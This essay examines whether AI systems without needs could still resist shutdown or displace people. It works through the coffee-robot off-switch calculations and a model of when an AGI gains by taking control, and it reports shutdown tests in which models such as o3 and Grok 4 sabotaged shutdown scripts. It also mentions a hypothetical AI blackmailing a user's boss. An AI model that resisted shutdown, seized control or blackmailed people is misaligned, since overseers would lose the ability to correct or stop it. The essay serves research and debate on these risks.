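Heylighen starts with things that exist only as long as something flows through them, such as rivers, flames and animals. Gravity drives a river from outside, and the river does nothing to refill itself in a drought, whereas a thirsty animal walks to a water hole. Heylighen attributes this difference to natural selection, which has eliminated the organisms that failed to act in such ways and left survivors with an internal drive towards survival, growth and reproduction.

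Natural selection works by killing, so an individual cannot safely learn from it. Organisms have therefore evolved what the psychologist Donald Campbell called "vicarious selectors", inner mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can do fatal harm. An animal that bites a bitter berry spits it out, so the taste does the selecting instead of the poison. A bacterium changes direction when the concentration of food around it falls. Even a cell membrane selects, because it admits some molecules and keeps others out.

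More complex animals have layers of these selectors. Pain makes a walker pull back from a thorn, and imagining the pain lets her avoid the bush altogether. Hormones, the immune system, fear, curiosity and social norms also act as selectors. They often conflict, and Heylighen stresses that no part of the organism combines them into a single score. They can also be wrong, since some sweet fruit is poisonous, but evolution weeds out creatures that systematically make fatal mistakes. People can also reflect on several possible futures before choosing their own goals, an ability Heylighen calls "autotely".

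Heylighen argues that AI systems have none of this. They do not make their own components or maintain a flow of resources. If the power failed, an AI system would stop, and it "would not itself take any measure" to restore the supply. Such a system is allotelic, meaning that its goals come from its users, and it can at most choose subordinate goals that serve theirs. Developers and customers select AI for usefulness, whereas natural selection favours animals that can survive alone. Heylighen calls what a language model learns to favour in training "acquired preferences", and contrasts them with the "inherent values" of an organism. Those values depend on a body that has to stay alive, so they persist whether or not anyone is asking for help.

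From this he concludes that AI has no inherent desire to dominate or exterminate people, and that it cannot suffer. He is more worried that a system trained to please its users will confirm their delusions. (He has a separate argument, about the impossibility of calculating every consequence of an action, against the idea that AI systems would seek power as a means to other goals.)

His remark about the power supply is true of a chatbot because engineers have given the job of keeping the power on to other equipment and the data centre's staff. If a company put an AI agent in charge of the building's generators, the agent would make decisions about its own power supply every day. It would still have no life to lose, but doing this task well would keep it running.

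The contrast between acquired and inherent values also offers less protection than Heylighen suggests. He argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, and he finds this reassuring because most published writing condemns murder and theft. But the same writing is full of people who plead, hide or fight to stay alive. If models can acquire a preference for honesty from text, they can presumably acquire a preference for survival in the same way. Heylighen can answer that this would only be imitation, and for a chatbot that distinction may be enough. But an agent's text includes the commands it sends to other software, so imitated self-protection could affect its operators in the same way as real self-protection.

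Heylighen also says that language models are active only while they process an input, so that between inputs "there is nothing that could be perturbed". Even if a user seems to upset a chatbot, the model's internal settings stay the same, and if the user deletes the conversation, no trace remains. This account fits a person typing questions into a chat window better than it fits an agent, which uses the result of each action as the input to its next step and may run for hours without a new request. Many agents also keep notes that they consult later, and a false note is a lasting perturbation because it can spoil the next day's work.

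A defender could reply that the false note damages the task but leaves the agent no worse off. That seems right for present agents. But the argument then depends on the claim that an agent has no good of its own, and the idleness between prompts adds little, since a dry seed may spend years doing almost nothing and still need water to become a plant.

Heylighen doubts that a body would give an AI needs. Robots have sensors, but otherwise their bodies are mostly hard, inert material that needs nothing except a recharge. They lack the network of hormones, cells and tissues that makes an animal sensitive to any threat to its survival. He thinks nobody is yet ready to build an autopoietic system as autonomous and sensitive as an organism, but he does not claim that only biological organisms could ever have experiences.

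### Machines that regulate themselves

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building machines with needs. They observed that engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without specifying whose goals. They argued that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have its own overarching goal of self-preservation. Organisms pursue that goal through homeostasis, keeping conditions inside the body, such as temperature, within the range that life requires. According to Man and Damasio, feelings in creatures with minds are the mental expression of how well homeostasis is working.

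Man and Damasio wanted robots made of soft materials, partly because these can help a machine sense its own condition in more detail. Other engineers had already made electronic skins that locate damage and soft circuits that repair themselves. This partly answers Heylighen's point about hard, inert bodies. Man and Damasio expected their machines to work better across different environments and to have equivalents of feeling. Their paper was a proposal, so it could not show that such a machine would feel anything. A sensor that detects a tear in the skin can send a signal to the robot's controller, but that signal alone does not establish that the robot feels pain.

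The mathematics for such a machine already existed. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), by Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, sets out a theory of how animals learn to meet their bodily needs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward, a number that the designer supplies. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, an outcome is rewarding to an animal when it brings the animal's body closer to its ideal state.

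They write the state of the body at time t as H_t, a list of variables such as glucose level and temperature. Each variable has an ideal value, or set point. The drive, D(H_t), measures how far the body is from its set points, and the reward for an outcome is the fall in drive that it causes:

r = D(H_t) − D(H_t+1)

A robot might have a single variable, the charge in its battery, with a set point of 80 per cent. In the simplest version, D is the distance from 80, so at 30 per cent D is 50. If the robot charges to 50 per cent, D falls to 30 and the reward is 20. If it then works until the battery is down to 40 per cent, D rises to 40 and the reward is −10. Charging from 80 to 95 per cent would give a reward of −15, because charge above the set point is also a deviation.

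The first slice of bread matters more to a starving man than the fifth, so Keramati and Gutkin let D grow faster than a variable's distance from its set point. Their general formula raises each variable's distance to a power n, adds up the results and takes the m-th root. With n = 4, m = 2 and one variable, D is the square of the distance. For a robot with a set point of 80 per cent, charging from 30 to 50 per cent then gives a reward of 50² − 30² = 1,600. Charging from 60 to 80 per cent takes the same amount of electricity but gives a quarter of the reward, 20² − 0² = 400.

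The theory also requires the agent to value early rewards more than late ones. Suppose two robots' batteries start at 30 per cent and finish at 80 per cent three hours later. One robot charges in the first hour and the other in the third. In the simplest version, each collects a total reward of 50, even if the one that waits runs flat first, because the total depends only on where the battery starts and ends. If every hour of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the robot that charges early still earns 50 and the other earns 40.5. Keramati and Gutkin proved that with any discounting of this kind, the behaviour that earns the most reward also minimises the total deviation, discounted in the same way.

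An agent trained like this can learn to act before it lacks anything. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals were given a distinctive signal each day and then injected with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, because their bodies had learned to compensate in advance. A simulated agent using the formula learned the same response. A robot might learn to charge before a regular power cut, or to avoid the person who usually unplugs it, if it were able to. Later researchers have applied the approach in deep learning, the technology behind language models, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses it to study eating over long periods.

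A designer can use a few lines of code to give a machine a drive to maintain itself, but this may not give it a need in Jonas's sense. Nothing in the equation makes a full battery good for the robot. If a programmer changed the set point from 80 to 5 per cent, the robot would learn to keep its battery almost flat just as persistently.

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) make a similar complaint about earlier "homeostatic" machines in *Need is All You Need*. Designers had told these machines to keep certain arbitrary values within a range, but how well the machines worked did not depend on the outcome. Man and colleagues tried to build a network that was vulnerable to its own mistakes. The network recognised handwritten digits, and at regular intervals it could "ingest" a digit or reject it. Ingesting a digit changed its learning rate, the amount by which it adjusts itself after each example. Digits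 from 0 to 4 lowered the rate and digits from 5 to 9 raised it. Before ingesting or rejecting a digit, the network tested two simulated versions of itself on recent examples, one with the changed learning rate and one without, and chose the more accurate version.

The researchers then made the world unstable by swapping the labels of two digits, so that every nine, for example, counted as a zero. Without swaps, a conventional network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating one. With 500 swaps per pass through the data, about one for every hundred digits, the conventional network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. A third network, whose learning rate varied at random, performed erratically. The self-regulating network raised its learning rate quickly in unstable periods, but its weakness was that it lowered the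 rate slowly once they ended.

This is evidence that self-regulation can be useful, though Man and colleagues used only two simple sets of images and did not compare their network with standard methods for adjusting the learning rate. It is weaker evidence that the network needed anything. In their published pseudocode, the learning rate moves in the direction the network predicted even if the network misclassified the digit, so a mistake is less dangerous to it than their description implies. At worst, the network becomes bad at recognising digits. Man and colleagues say accurate recognition is desirable "to the agent itself", but they chose the rule in the code, which compares two accuracy scores and keeps the higher.

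They also saw the danger in their programme, and asked of robots built for self-preservation, "what could possibly go wrong?" They mention a remedy from the 2019 proposal, which is to give the machines more feelings so that they can understand the self-interest of others and have empathy. That might help, but swindlers also understand what other people want, and humans, who have both empathy and a strong wish to survive, have fought each other throughout history.

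### Why anyone would build in a survival goal

Researchers have practical reasons, as well as curiosity, to make machines that look after themselves. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), by Hiroshi Yamakawa of the University of Tokyo, lists several. A space probe may have to work for many years with nobody near enough to repair it. Military machines may have to endure the deep sea or a battlefield. A system that manages a power grid or a transport network would have to keep running for years, and a household robot would be more useful if it maintained itself. Yamakawa drew up the list in conversation with ChatGPT, so these are plausible uses, not evidence that anyone is building such systems with survival as a goal. He also writes that everyday AI systems have no motivation for long-term survival.

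The case is strongest for spacecraft, because a radio message to a distant probe can take hours to arrive. They already have a simple form of self-protection. When the onboard computer detects a serious fault, it typically shuts down nonessential systems, turns the solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions from Earth. The engineers wanted the craft to survive for the sake of the mission, and they left people to decide what to do next.

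Military buyers would probably want something similar. A drone that avoids enemy fire is more useful than one that doesn't, but a drone that put its own survival first would be useless to a commander who needed to sacrifice it. At home, a robot that keeps its joints oiled is convenient, but customers would return one that refused to be switched off. In all of these uses, customers have reason to want a machine that maintains itself but puts orders first. Designers therefore have little reason to make survival a machine's final goal, but plenty of reason to include it among the goals that guide the machine's conduct. How safe the machine is then depends on how reliably its other goals override survival.

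The lack of needs in present AI systems is therefore not a law of nature. They seem to lack needs in Jonas's sense because engineers have not yet been able to build a machine that continually produces its own parts and dies if it stops. Their lack of drives is a design choice, and makers of vacuum cleaners and spacecraft have already built drives into their machines on a small scale. A defender of premise 2 could instead claim only that an AI system has no drive to survive unless somebody gives it one. That is more plausible, but it assumes that a drive to survive has to be a separate part that a designer includes or leaves out.

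## Survival as a means to other goals

A machine built without any drive to survive can still act to stay on if that helps with its task. This possibility is the main challenge to premise 3, which holds that something without needs has no motive to survive, gather resources or displace anyone.

Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun defended the premise in "Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 Scientific American article. They argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Intelligence alone does not produce that drive, they wrote, "any more than horns do." LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where he and Zador debated Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*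 is a transcript of the exchange.

Russell asked the others to imagine a machine whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Another character in its world, a "human", might switch it off, and the machine has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for fetching the coffee then includes pressing the button, even though nobody has given the machine hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct. LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

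### The general claim

Russell's machine illustrates instrumental convergence, the claim that survival, resources and power help with so many final goals that most capable agents would seek them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) names Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) as the claim's most prominent advocates. Bostrom called an instrumental goal convergent if reaching it would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals.

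Survival is the most obvious candidate for a goal that serves other goals, since a machine that is off can't pursue them. Other candidates are gaining resources, information and intelligence, and keeping one's options open. Advocates of this idea also include keeping the same final goal. A robot whose only goal was to make coffee would have a reason to stop somebody from changing that goal to making tea, because it would then make less coffee.

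None of this requires anything to be good or bad for the machine, so the argument from autopoiesis does not answer it.

### The coffee calculation

Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch a cup of coffee, for which it scores 1 point. There is a 5 per cent chance that somebody will switch the robot off on the way. The robot can disable its switch before it sets out, but it loses 0.01 points for the time and effort. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.95. If it disables the switch, it is sure to fetch the coffee and scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A robot that chooses the higher expected score will disable the switch, even though it gets no points for surviving.

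Now suppose the designers subtract 0.1 for interfering with the switch. Disabling it is then worth 0.89, which is less than 0.95, so the robot leaves it alone.

Russell is right that a goal can give a robot a motive to stay switched on. The robot has no needs, and its goal comes entirely from the person who wants the coffee, so premise 3 is false as it stands. But LeCun is right that the motive is not inevitable, because adding one term to the robot's objective reversed its choice.

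A penalty for disabling the switch works only if it is large enough. The robot gains by disabling the switch when the chance of shutdown multiplied by the value of the task is greater than what the robot loses by disabling it, including the penalty. In the example, that is 0.05 against 0.11, so the robot leaves the switch alone. If the task were worth 3 instead of 1, the first figure would rise to 0.15 and the robot would disable the switch despite the penalty. It would also do so if the task were still worth 1 but the chance of shutdown rose to 20 per cent. The penalty also has to cover other ways of preventing shutdown. A robot that loses points for touching its switch may still lock the door to the room where the switch is.

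Russell overstated his case when he said that the machine would press the button if there were any chance of shutdown, "however small". That is true only if pressing it doesn't lower the machine's utility. If pressing it lowers utility by 0.01, a robot with no penalty should ignore any chance of shutdown below 1 per cent.

The robot's interest in staying on also differs from an animal's. A dog would not give up its life just because another dog could take its place, but an agent that survives only for the sake of a task has no reason to insist on doing the task itself. Suppose a second robot is ready to take over and would succeed 98 times in 100. If the first robot leaves its switch alone, the chance that the coffee arrives is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.999, so disabling the switch is no longer worthwhile.

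### Safeguards and their limits

LeCun pointed out that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to stay on, and anybody can turn it off. This is true of tasks that end, such as Drexler's bounded services. But Elliot Olds, another participant in the debate, imagined telling an AI to make as much money as possible on the stock market. That task is never finished, so the AI would always have a reason to stay on.

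LeCun's main answer was that designers would include safeguards and a way to add new ones when something went wrong. He compared the worry to a warning that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true, but nobody would build such a car. He mentioned that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as evidence that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found this unremarkable, since the company had noticed bad side effects and corrected them.

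The example supports both of them, because it shows that competent people do choose bad objectives and that they can replace those objectives. But Facebook's software could not resist the replacement. LeCun's plan depends on much more capable systems also being unable to resist, which might not be true if keeping one's final goal is a convergent goal.

Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that an agent can abandon its goal without being irrational, roughly because instrumental rationality only requires it to pursue the goals it currently has. This may be correct about rationality. But a machine that ranks its options by how much coffee they produce will give a low rank to letting somebody change its goal to tea, whether or not accepting the change would be irrational.

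LeCun and Zador also proposed building machines solely to stop other machines that had gone wrong. LeCun expected a specialised guardian to always beat a general intelligence with similar computing power. Russell found the proposal terrifying. Bengio understood Russell's concern to be that the guardians would be armed and could have badly chosen goals themselves. LeCun answered that they would be like police with authority only over AI systems. That describes the goals he would want them to have, but the original problem is how to give a machine the goals we want.

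Zador raised a different objection, asking why killing the human would be the robot's best plan, since it would risk retaliation. He added that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Zador's objection is a good reason to doubt that a coffee robot would turn to murder, but in making it he concedes that the robot might resist shutdown.

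Bengio thought the dispute came down to whether people could give machines the right goals. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, but that Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

One of LeCun's replies was that nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine that could invent new strategies to reach an objective in the real world, and that until somebody did, they were arguing about the sex of angels. This reply is less convincing now that developers sell AI agents that choose their own subgoals over hours of work.

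### When a machine has years to run

A machine that expects to work for a long time has more to lose from shutdown than one that fetches a single cup. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, extends the calculation to repeated steps. An AGI earns a reward, r, at every step while it runs. At each step there is a probability, p, that people shut it down for good. The AGI also discounts later rewards by a factor γ, which is less than 1, for every step of delay. If it cooperates indefinitely, its expected total is

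r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

If it takes control at once, it pays a cost, C, gives up the reward for that step and then runs forever without risk. Its total is

−C + γr / (1 − γ)

With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, cooperating has a value of 50.25 and taking control has a value of 99 − C. Taking control therefore has the higher value if C is less than 48.75, which is nearly 49 steps of reward. As in the coffee example, a designer can reverse the choice with a large enough penalty. For instance, a penalty of 60 would reduce the value of taking control to at most 39, below the 50.25 from cooperating.

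These results depend heavily on the numbers. If γ is 0.5, cooperating is worth 1.98 and taking control is worth at most 1, so a short-sighted AGI would cooperate even if taking control carried no penalty beyond the lost step. A far-sighted AGI would also cooperate if the chance of shutdown were only one in ten thousand per step, because the step it would lose by taking control would be worth slightly more than the safety it would gain.

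Saklakov also assumes that an attempt to take control always succeeds, and the conclusion depends heavily on this. If a failed attempt led to immediate and permanent shutdown, then with the original numbers, an attempt with an even chance of success would be worth at most half of 99, or 49.5, which is less than the 50.25 from cooperating. This illustrates Zador's point about retaliation. The threat of shutdown gives people some protection from a machine whose estimated chance of success is low, but less as the machine becomes more capable.

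Suspicion can strengthen an AGI's incentive to take control. If nervous operators raise the chance of shutdown from 1 to 5 per cent per step, the value of cooperating falls to about 16.8, and taking control is the better option if the losses from doing so are below about 82. Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible with an AGI that would lose nothing by fighting, because rational people would expect the attack and try to shut it down first.

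### A bias without a guarantee

So far the goal has been fixed, but instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals. In the best-known mathematical argument for it, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) showed that, under certain conditions, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour actions that keep more outcomes available. For example, suppose an agent can either shut itself down or go through a door and then choose between two rooms. The scores 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three endings in six different orders. Shutdown gets the top score in two of them and one of the rooms gets it in the other four, so going through the door is usually the better choice. With nine rooms behind the door, shutdown would be best in only a tenth of the possible orders.

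In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also considers agents with randomly chosen desires. He finds that being rational biases them towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping the desires they have, and towards keeping their options open. He doubts that disempowering people would serve the last of these, since an agent that did so would have fewer others to interact with. These biases are also much weaker than guarantees, and an agent whose particular goal favours a different choice will not follow them.

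Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that agents would seek power, which he understands as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. On this definition, an agent almost always has more power if it survives than if it is destroyed. A surviving agent can do nothing and let the world run as it would have without the agent, but it usually has other choices as well. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely than not to prefer survival, and may make sacrifices or take risks to secure it.

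Most real choices, however, open some possibilities and close others, and then it may be impossible to tell which option brings more power. Tarsney proves this with an example, simplified here to four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the rest. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should take the first option, because it can then avoid that outcome for certain instead of facing it one time in six. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a chance of a half instead of a third. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

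This difficulty largely disappears for an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney thinks most agents would find such power tempting unless they already expected to do very well without it or stood to lose a great deal by seeking it. In a world with many agents, where none can hope for that much power, instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting how they will behave.

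He also argues that a bias need not be a guarantee to matter, since an even chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. That is fair if the chance is anywhere near even, but the theorems cannot establish that it is, because they treat the agent's goals as random and developers do not choose goals at random.

### Finding power useful and pursuing it at any cost

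In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticizes the argument from instrumental convergence by separating three claims that its advocates often treat as one: that power would help many agents to reach their goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third claim makes AI a threat to human civilization, and it does not follow from the other two. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

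Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about people who live elsewhere. But states also hold back because their rivals can retaliate, and an agent with the nearly absolute power that Tarsney describes would not have that reason. To hold back, it would have to care about people more than about everything it could gain by disregarding them.

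Thorstad thinks that capable AI systems probably would care enough. He accepts that training can produce faulty goals. In one experiment, an agent meant to water tomatoes was rewarded for seeing few dry ones, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. But he denies that such mistakes have come close to the scale a catastrophe would require. Russell once imagined a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible, which gave every living person tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

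That is evidence that language models understand instructions less literally than the machines in the old thought experiments. It is weak evidence of how they will act, because a system can condemn an atrocity in conversation and still take a harmful step during a long task, especially if the step looks minor.

Thorstad's criticism of Turner and colleagues' theorem is stronger. They count how many rearrangements of an agent's values would lead it to avoid shutdown. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her, and swapping those two values would make him a robber. This does not show that he narrowly escaped becoming one, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. Training does not assign an AI system's values at random either. Counting possible goals is therefore not enough to predict what an AI system will do, and we have to look at how developers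 train it and how it behaves.

He also shows how easily the count can change. Suppose the designers replace the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. A sensible reply is that the states in Dreamland are so alike that an agent would treat them as one. But then the number of states was never a good guide to what agents want, and the original argument about shutdown is much weaker.

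*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic difficulty with Bostrom's argument, which needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. In the coffee example, an action promotes the goal if it makes the coffee more likely to arrive. The paper expresses doubt that such accounts can support the alarming conclusions in general. This is less of a problem for the robot, because its designers have already specified how it compares its options.

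Thorstad's objections considerably weaken the claim that almost any advanced AI would try to overpower humanity by default, but they do not affect the coffee robot example. The robot's reason to disable its off switch comes from its goal of fetching coffee and does not depend on how many other goals would give it the same reason.

### The frame problem

Heylighen argues that no real intelligence could calculate the best way to reach a single goal, because it could not examine everything that might be relevant. AI researchers call this the frame problem. Chess, with about 30 possible moves per turn and about 60 turns per game, has roughly 4 × 10^88 sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world is far less orderly. A machine that set out to remove every obstacle to making paperclips, a standard example in this debate, would have to consider hurricanes,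 rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds. The remedies would also interfere with one another, since replacing wood with metal to keep out termites increases the risk of rust.

According to Heylighen, living things cope because their many values draw their attention to what matters, while language models cope by choosing steps that seem plausible given what humans have written. A model designing a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing it had learned would make that a sensible continuation. A company could force a system to maximise one number, but he thinks this would make the system less flexible and therefore less intelligent.

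This is a good argument against a machine that calculates everything, but the case for instrumental convergence does not require such a machine. Chess programs can't examine 4 × 10^88 sequences either, but they beat the best human players by looking some way ahead and estimating which positions are promising. They also protect their queens, although their only goal is checkmate, because a queen is useful in almost any plan. Similarly, a coffee robot only needs to notice that someone is walking towards the switch, without having a list of every possible obstacle.

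Uncertainty can even strengthen the case for convergent goals. People who don't know what they will need next year save money, which they can use for nearly anything. An agent that cannot work out a complete plan may likewise benefit from simple rules, such as staying switched on and keeping resources in reserve.

Heylighen also allows that learned values may fail to filter out a harmful step. His example is an AI that tries to save its user from being fired by blackmailing the user's boss with incriminating information it has dug up. He expects developers to prevent such obvious wrongs with guardrails, meaning training that teaches a system to refuse unethical actions. This answer is much like LeCun's and has the same weakness, because it depends on the safeguards working, whereas the frame problem was supposed to show that the danger could not arise.

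### From staying on to displacing people

Even an agent that resists shutdown may have little use for more resources. A coffee robot that leaves its switch alone succeeds 95 per cent of the time, so even unlimited resources could add at most 0.05 to its score, and acquiring them would almost certainly lower the score by more than that. By contrast, more computing power and capital could always help the trader that Olds imagined to make more money. The argument that an agent that seeks survival will also seek resources therefore depends on the agent having an open-ended goal, or at least a very large one.

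Gathering resources leads to displacing people only if there is also a conflict. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would each accept whatever anyone else suggested. Each has complete power over the order without taking any from the others. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. People and machines might compete for electricity, land or control of the off switch, but how fiercely they competed would depend on what else was available to the machines.

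*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* (Potapov, 2026) argues that an AI could find plenty of resources without seeking control of the Earth, though most discussions assume otherwise. Machines do not need air, drinking water or a mild climate, and there is far more energy and raw material beyond the Earth than on it. Potapov suggests Mars as one possible site for machine industry, since it has carbon dioxide, water ice and a range of useful minerals. The machines would at first import precision parts from Earth and gradually learn to make them. He thinks this might be achievable over several decades to a century if AI greatly improved robotics and planning.

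He uses Saklakov's model to explain why such machines might cooperate. While they still needed parts from Earth, a war would cut off their supplies, so they would have a strong reason to avoid one. As they became more independent, people would lose the ability to shut them down, and the machines would have less reason to attack.

Potapov does not put numbers on this, but they are easy to calculate from the model. Suppose, as before, that γ is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent per step, but that the risk disappears after 20 steps because the machines have moved out of reach. The value of cooperating rises from 50.25 to about 83.5. Taking control is now the better choice only if the loss from doing so is less than about 15.5, instead of 48.75. A safe way out therefore makes cooperation more attractive, even to an AI that does not care about people.

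Replacement would be less likely if the machines built their own society on Mars and left the Earth alone, because there would then be two civilizations, and people would still run one of them.

But the argument gives a stronger reason for machines to leave Earth than to stay away. A machine with an open-ended goal could use the resources of both Mars and Earth, and Earth already has mines, power stations and factories. People would also remain a possible threat, since they could build rival machines. The independence that protects the machines from shutdown would also mean that they would lose less in a war with people. Moravec also described robots moving into space, and he did not think this would keep people on Earth safe from them.

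Potapov does not claim that leaving the Earth would make an AI benevolent, and he accepts that its long-term treatment of people would depend on its goals. He hopes that early cooperation would give people time to study and improve those goals. But while the machines still needed supplies from Earth, they would have good reason to cooperate whatever they planned later, so people could learn little from their good behaviour about what would happen once they could manage alone.

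## What tests and incidents show about self-preservation

The coffee robot shows that a machine without needs could have a reason to resist shutdown. Since 2024, several research groups have tested whether AI systems actually behave like that robot by putting language models in situations where somebody was about to switch them off or replace them. Some of the models resisted.

A model's resistance to shutdown has at least four possible explanations. The model might have a drive to survive, in which case it should resist even after it has finished its work. It might only be trying to finish its task, with survival as a means, in which case it should accept shutdown once the task is done. It might be acting out a story, because it learned from writing in which computers fight for their lives. If so, its behavior should change with details such as the characters' names. Or it might have misunderstood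 its instructions, in which case it should comply once they are clear.

### Palisade's maths problems

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known test. A model works through a series of simple maths problems, requesting each one with a command. Partway through, it receives a warning that its next request will run a script that shuts down the computer it is working on. The model can make the request and lose its chance to finish, or it can interfere with the script. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that in the first trials, OpenAI's o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown. With that instruction, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

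Palisade later extended the study to 13 models and, according to *Existential Indifference* (2026), more than 100,000 runs. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when given no instruction about it. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to zero for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When Palisade added that the model should comply even if it had not finished, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

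The models Palisade tested also resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is surprising because developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight. This difference in placement may explain why other accounts give higher figures. *Existential Indifference* reports resistance of up to 97 per cent despite an explicit instruction not to interfere, and Chin reports about 90 per cent for Grok 4 under the strengthened wording.

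The high rates of resistance to shutdown when models had no instruction to allow it are weak evidence of a drive to survive. As Thorstad points out, the testers told the models to complete a task and gave them no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. The models may have resisted only to finish the task.

Grok 4's behaviour is harder to attribute to confusion, because most readers would understand an instruction to comply even if the work is unfinished. It looks more like a very strong tendency to complete tasks. According to Chin, Palisade suggested that this tendency could come from training on mathematics and programming, where developers mainly reward correct final answers. A model trained this way may learn to work around obstacles to reaching the answer, including some of its instructions.

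Palisade also found that models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again. A drive to survive would produce this result, but so would a drive to finish the task, because a model that will run again may still finish the problems later.

### Changing the instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment designed to find out why models resist shutdown. The researchers first tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately made the request that would shut it down. A model that first looked around the file system or tried to save its answers failed, even if it never touched the shutdown script.

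| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after its machine is wiped | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three versions, in 500 runs of each.

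The last version is the most informative about motive, because it removes the conflict between the task and the shutdown. LeCun argued that a robot that has delivered the coffee has no reason to stay on. The three models behaved as he predicted, whereas a model with a drive to survive would have had as much reason to resist after the maths problems as before them.

Gemini's written reasoning also contains signs of confusion. Among runs where it did not comply at once, the reasoning included speculation that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in a third of cases under the first version and 89 per cent under the second. The DeepMind team concluded that the test offers little evidence of a drive to survive, though it did not rule out a mild preference for survival. The team saw a risk that a model could do harm by accident because its instructions can be read in a way nobody intended.

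A model that complies in all 1,000 runs may still resist in a later one. Even a model that resists once in every 1,000 runs, on average, has a better than one-in-three chance of complying in all 1,000.

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published an independent replication of Palisade's test with o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs when the system prompt asked it to allow shutdown, compared with 23.4 per cent in Palisade's larger sample. It never resisted in another 100 runs with instructions modelled on DeepMind's.

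One reader of the DeepMind post disputed the team's interpretation. He argued that the models had worked out that avoiding shutdown would help them with their task, but gave explicit instructions more weight. One of the investigators replied that this was only a "narrow" kind of instrumental convergence, tied to one task, and that the results gave no evidence of a general tendency to seek survival. The reader answered that he had been worried about the narrow kind all along, because the same reasoning would apply to many other tasks.

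As the investigator says, the experiment shows no general wish to survive. But a motive tied to a single task is still a motive, so it counts against premise 3. In practice, developers can tell a model in advance to put shutdown ahead of its task, but they can't write an instruction for every unwanted step that might help with some task.

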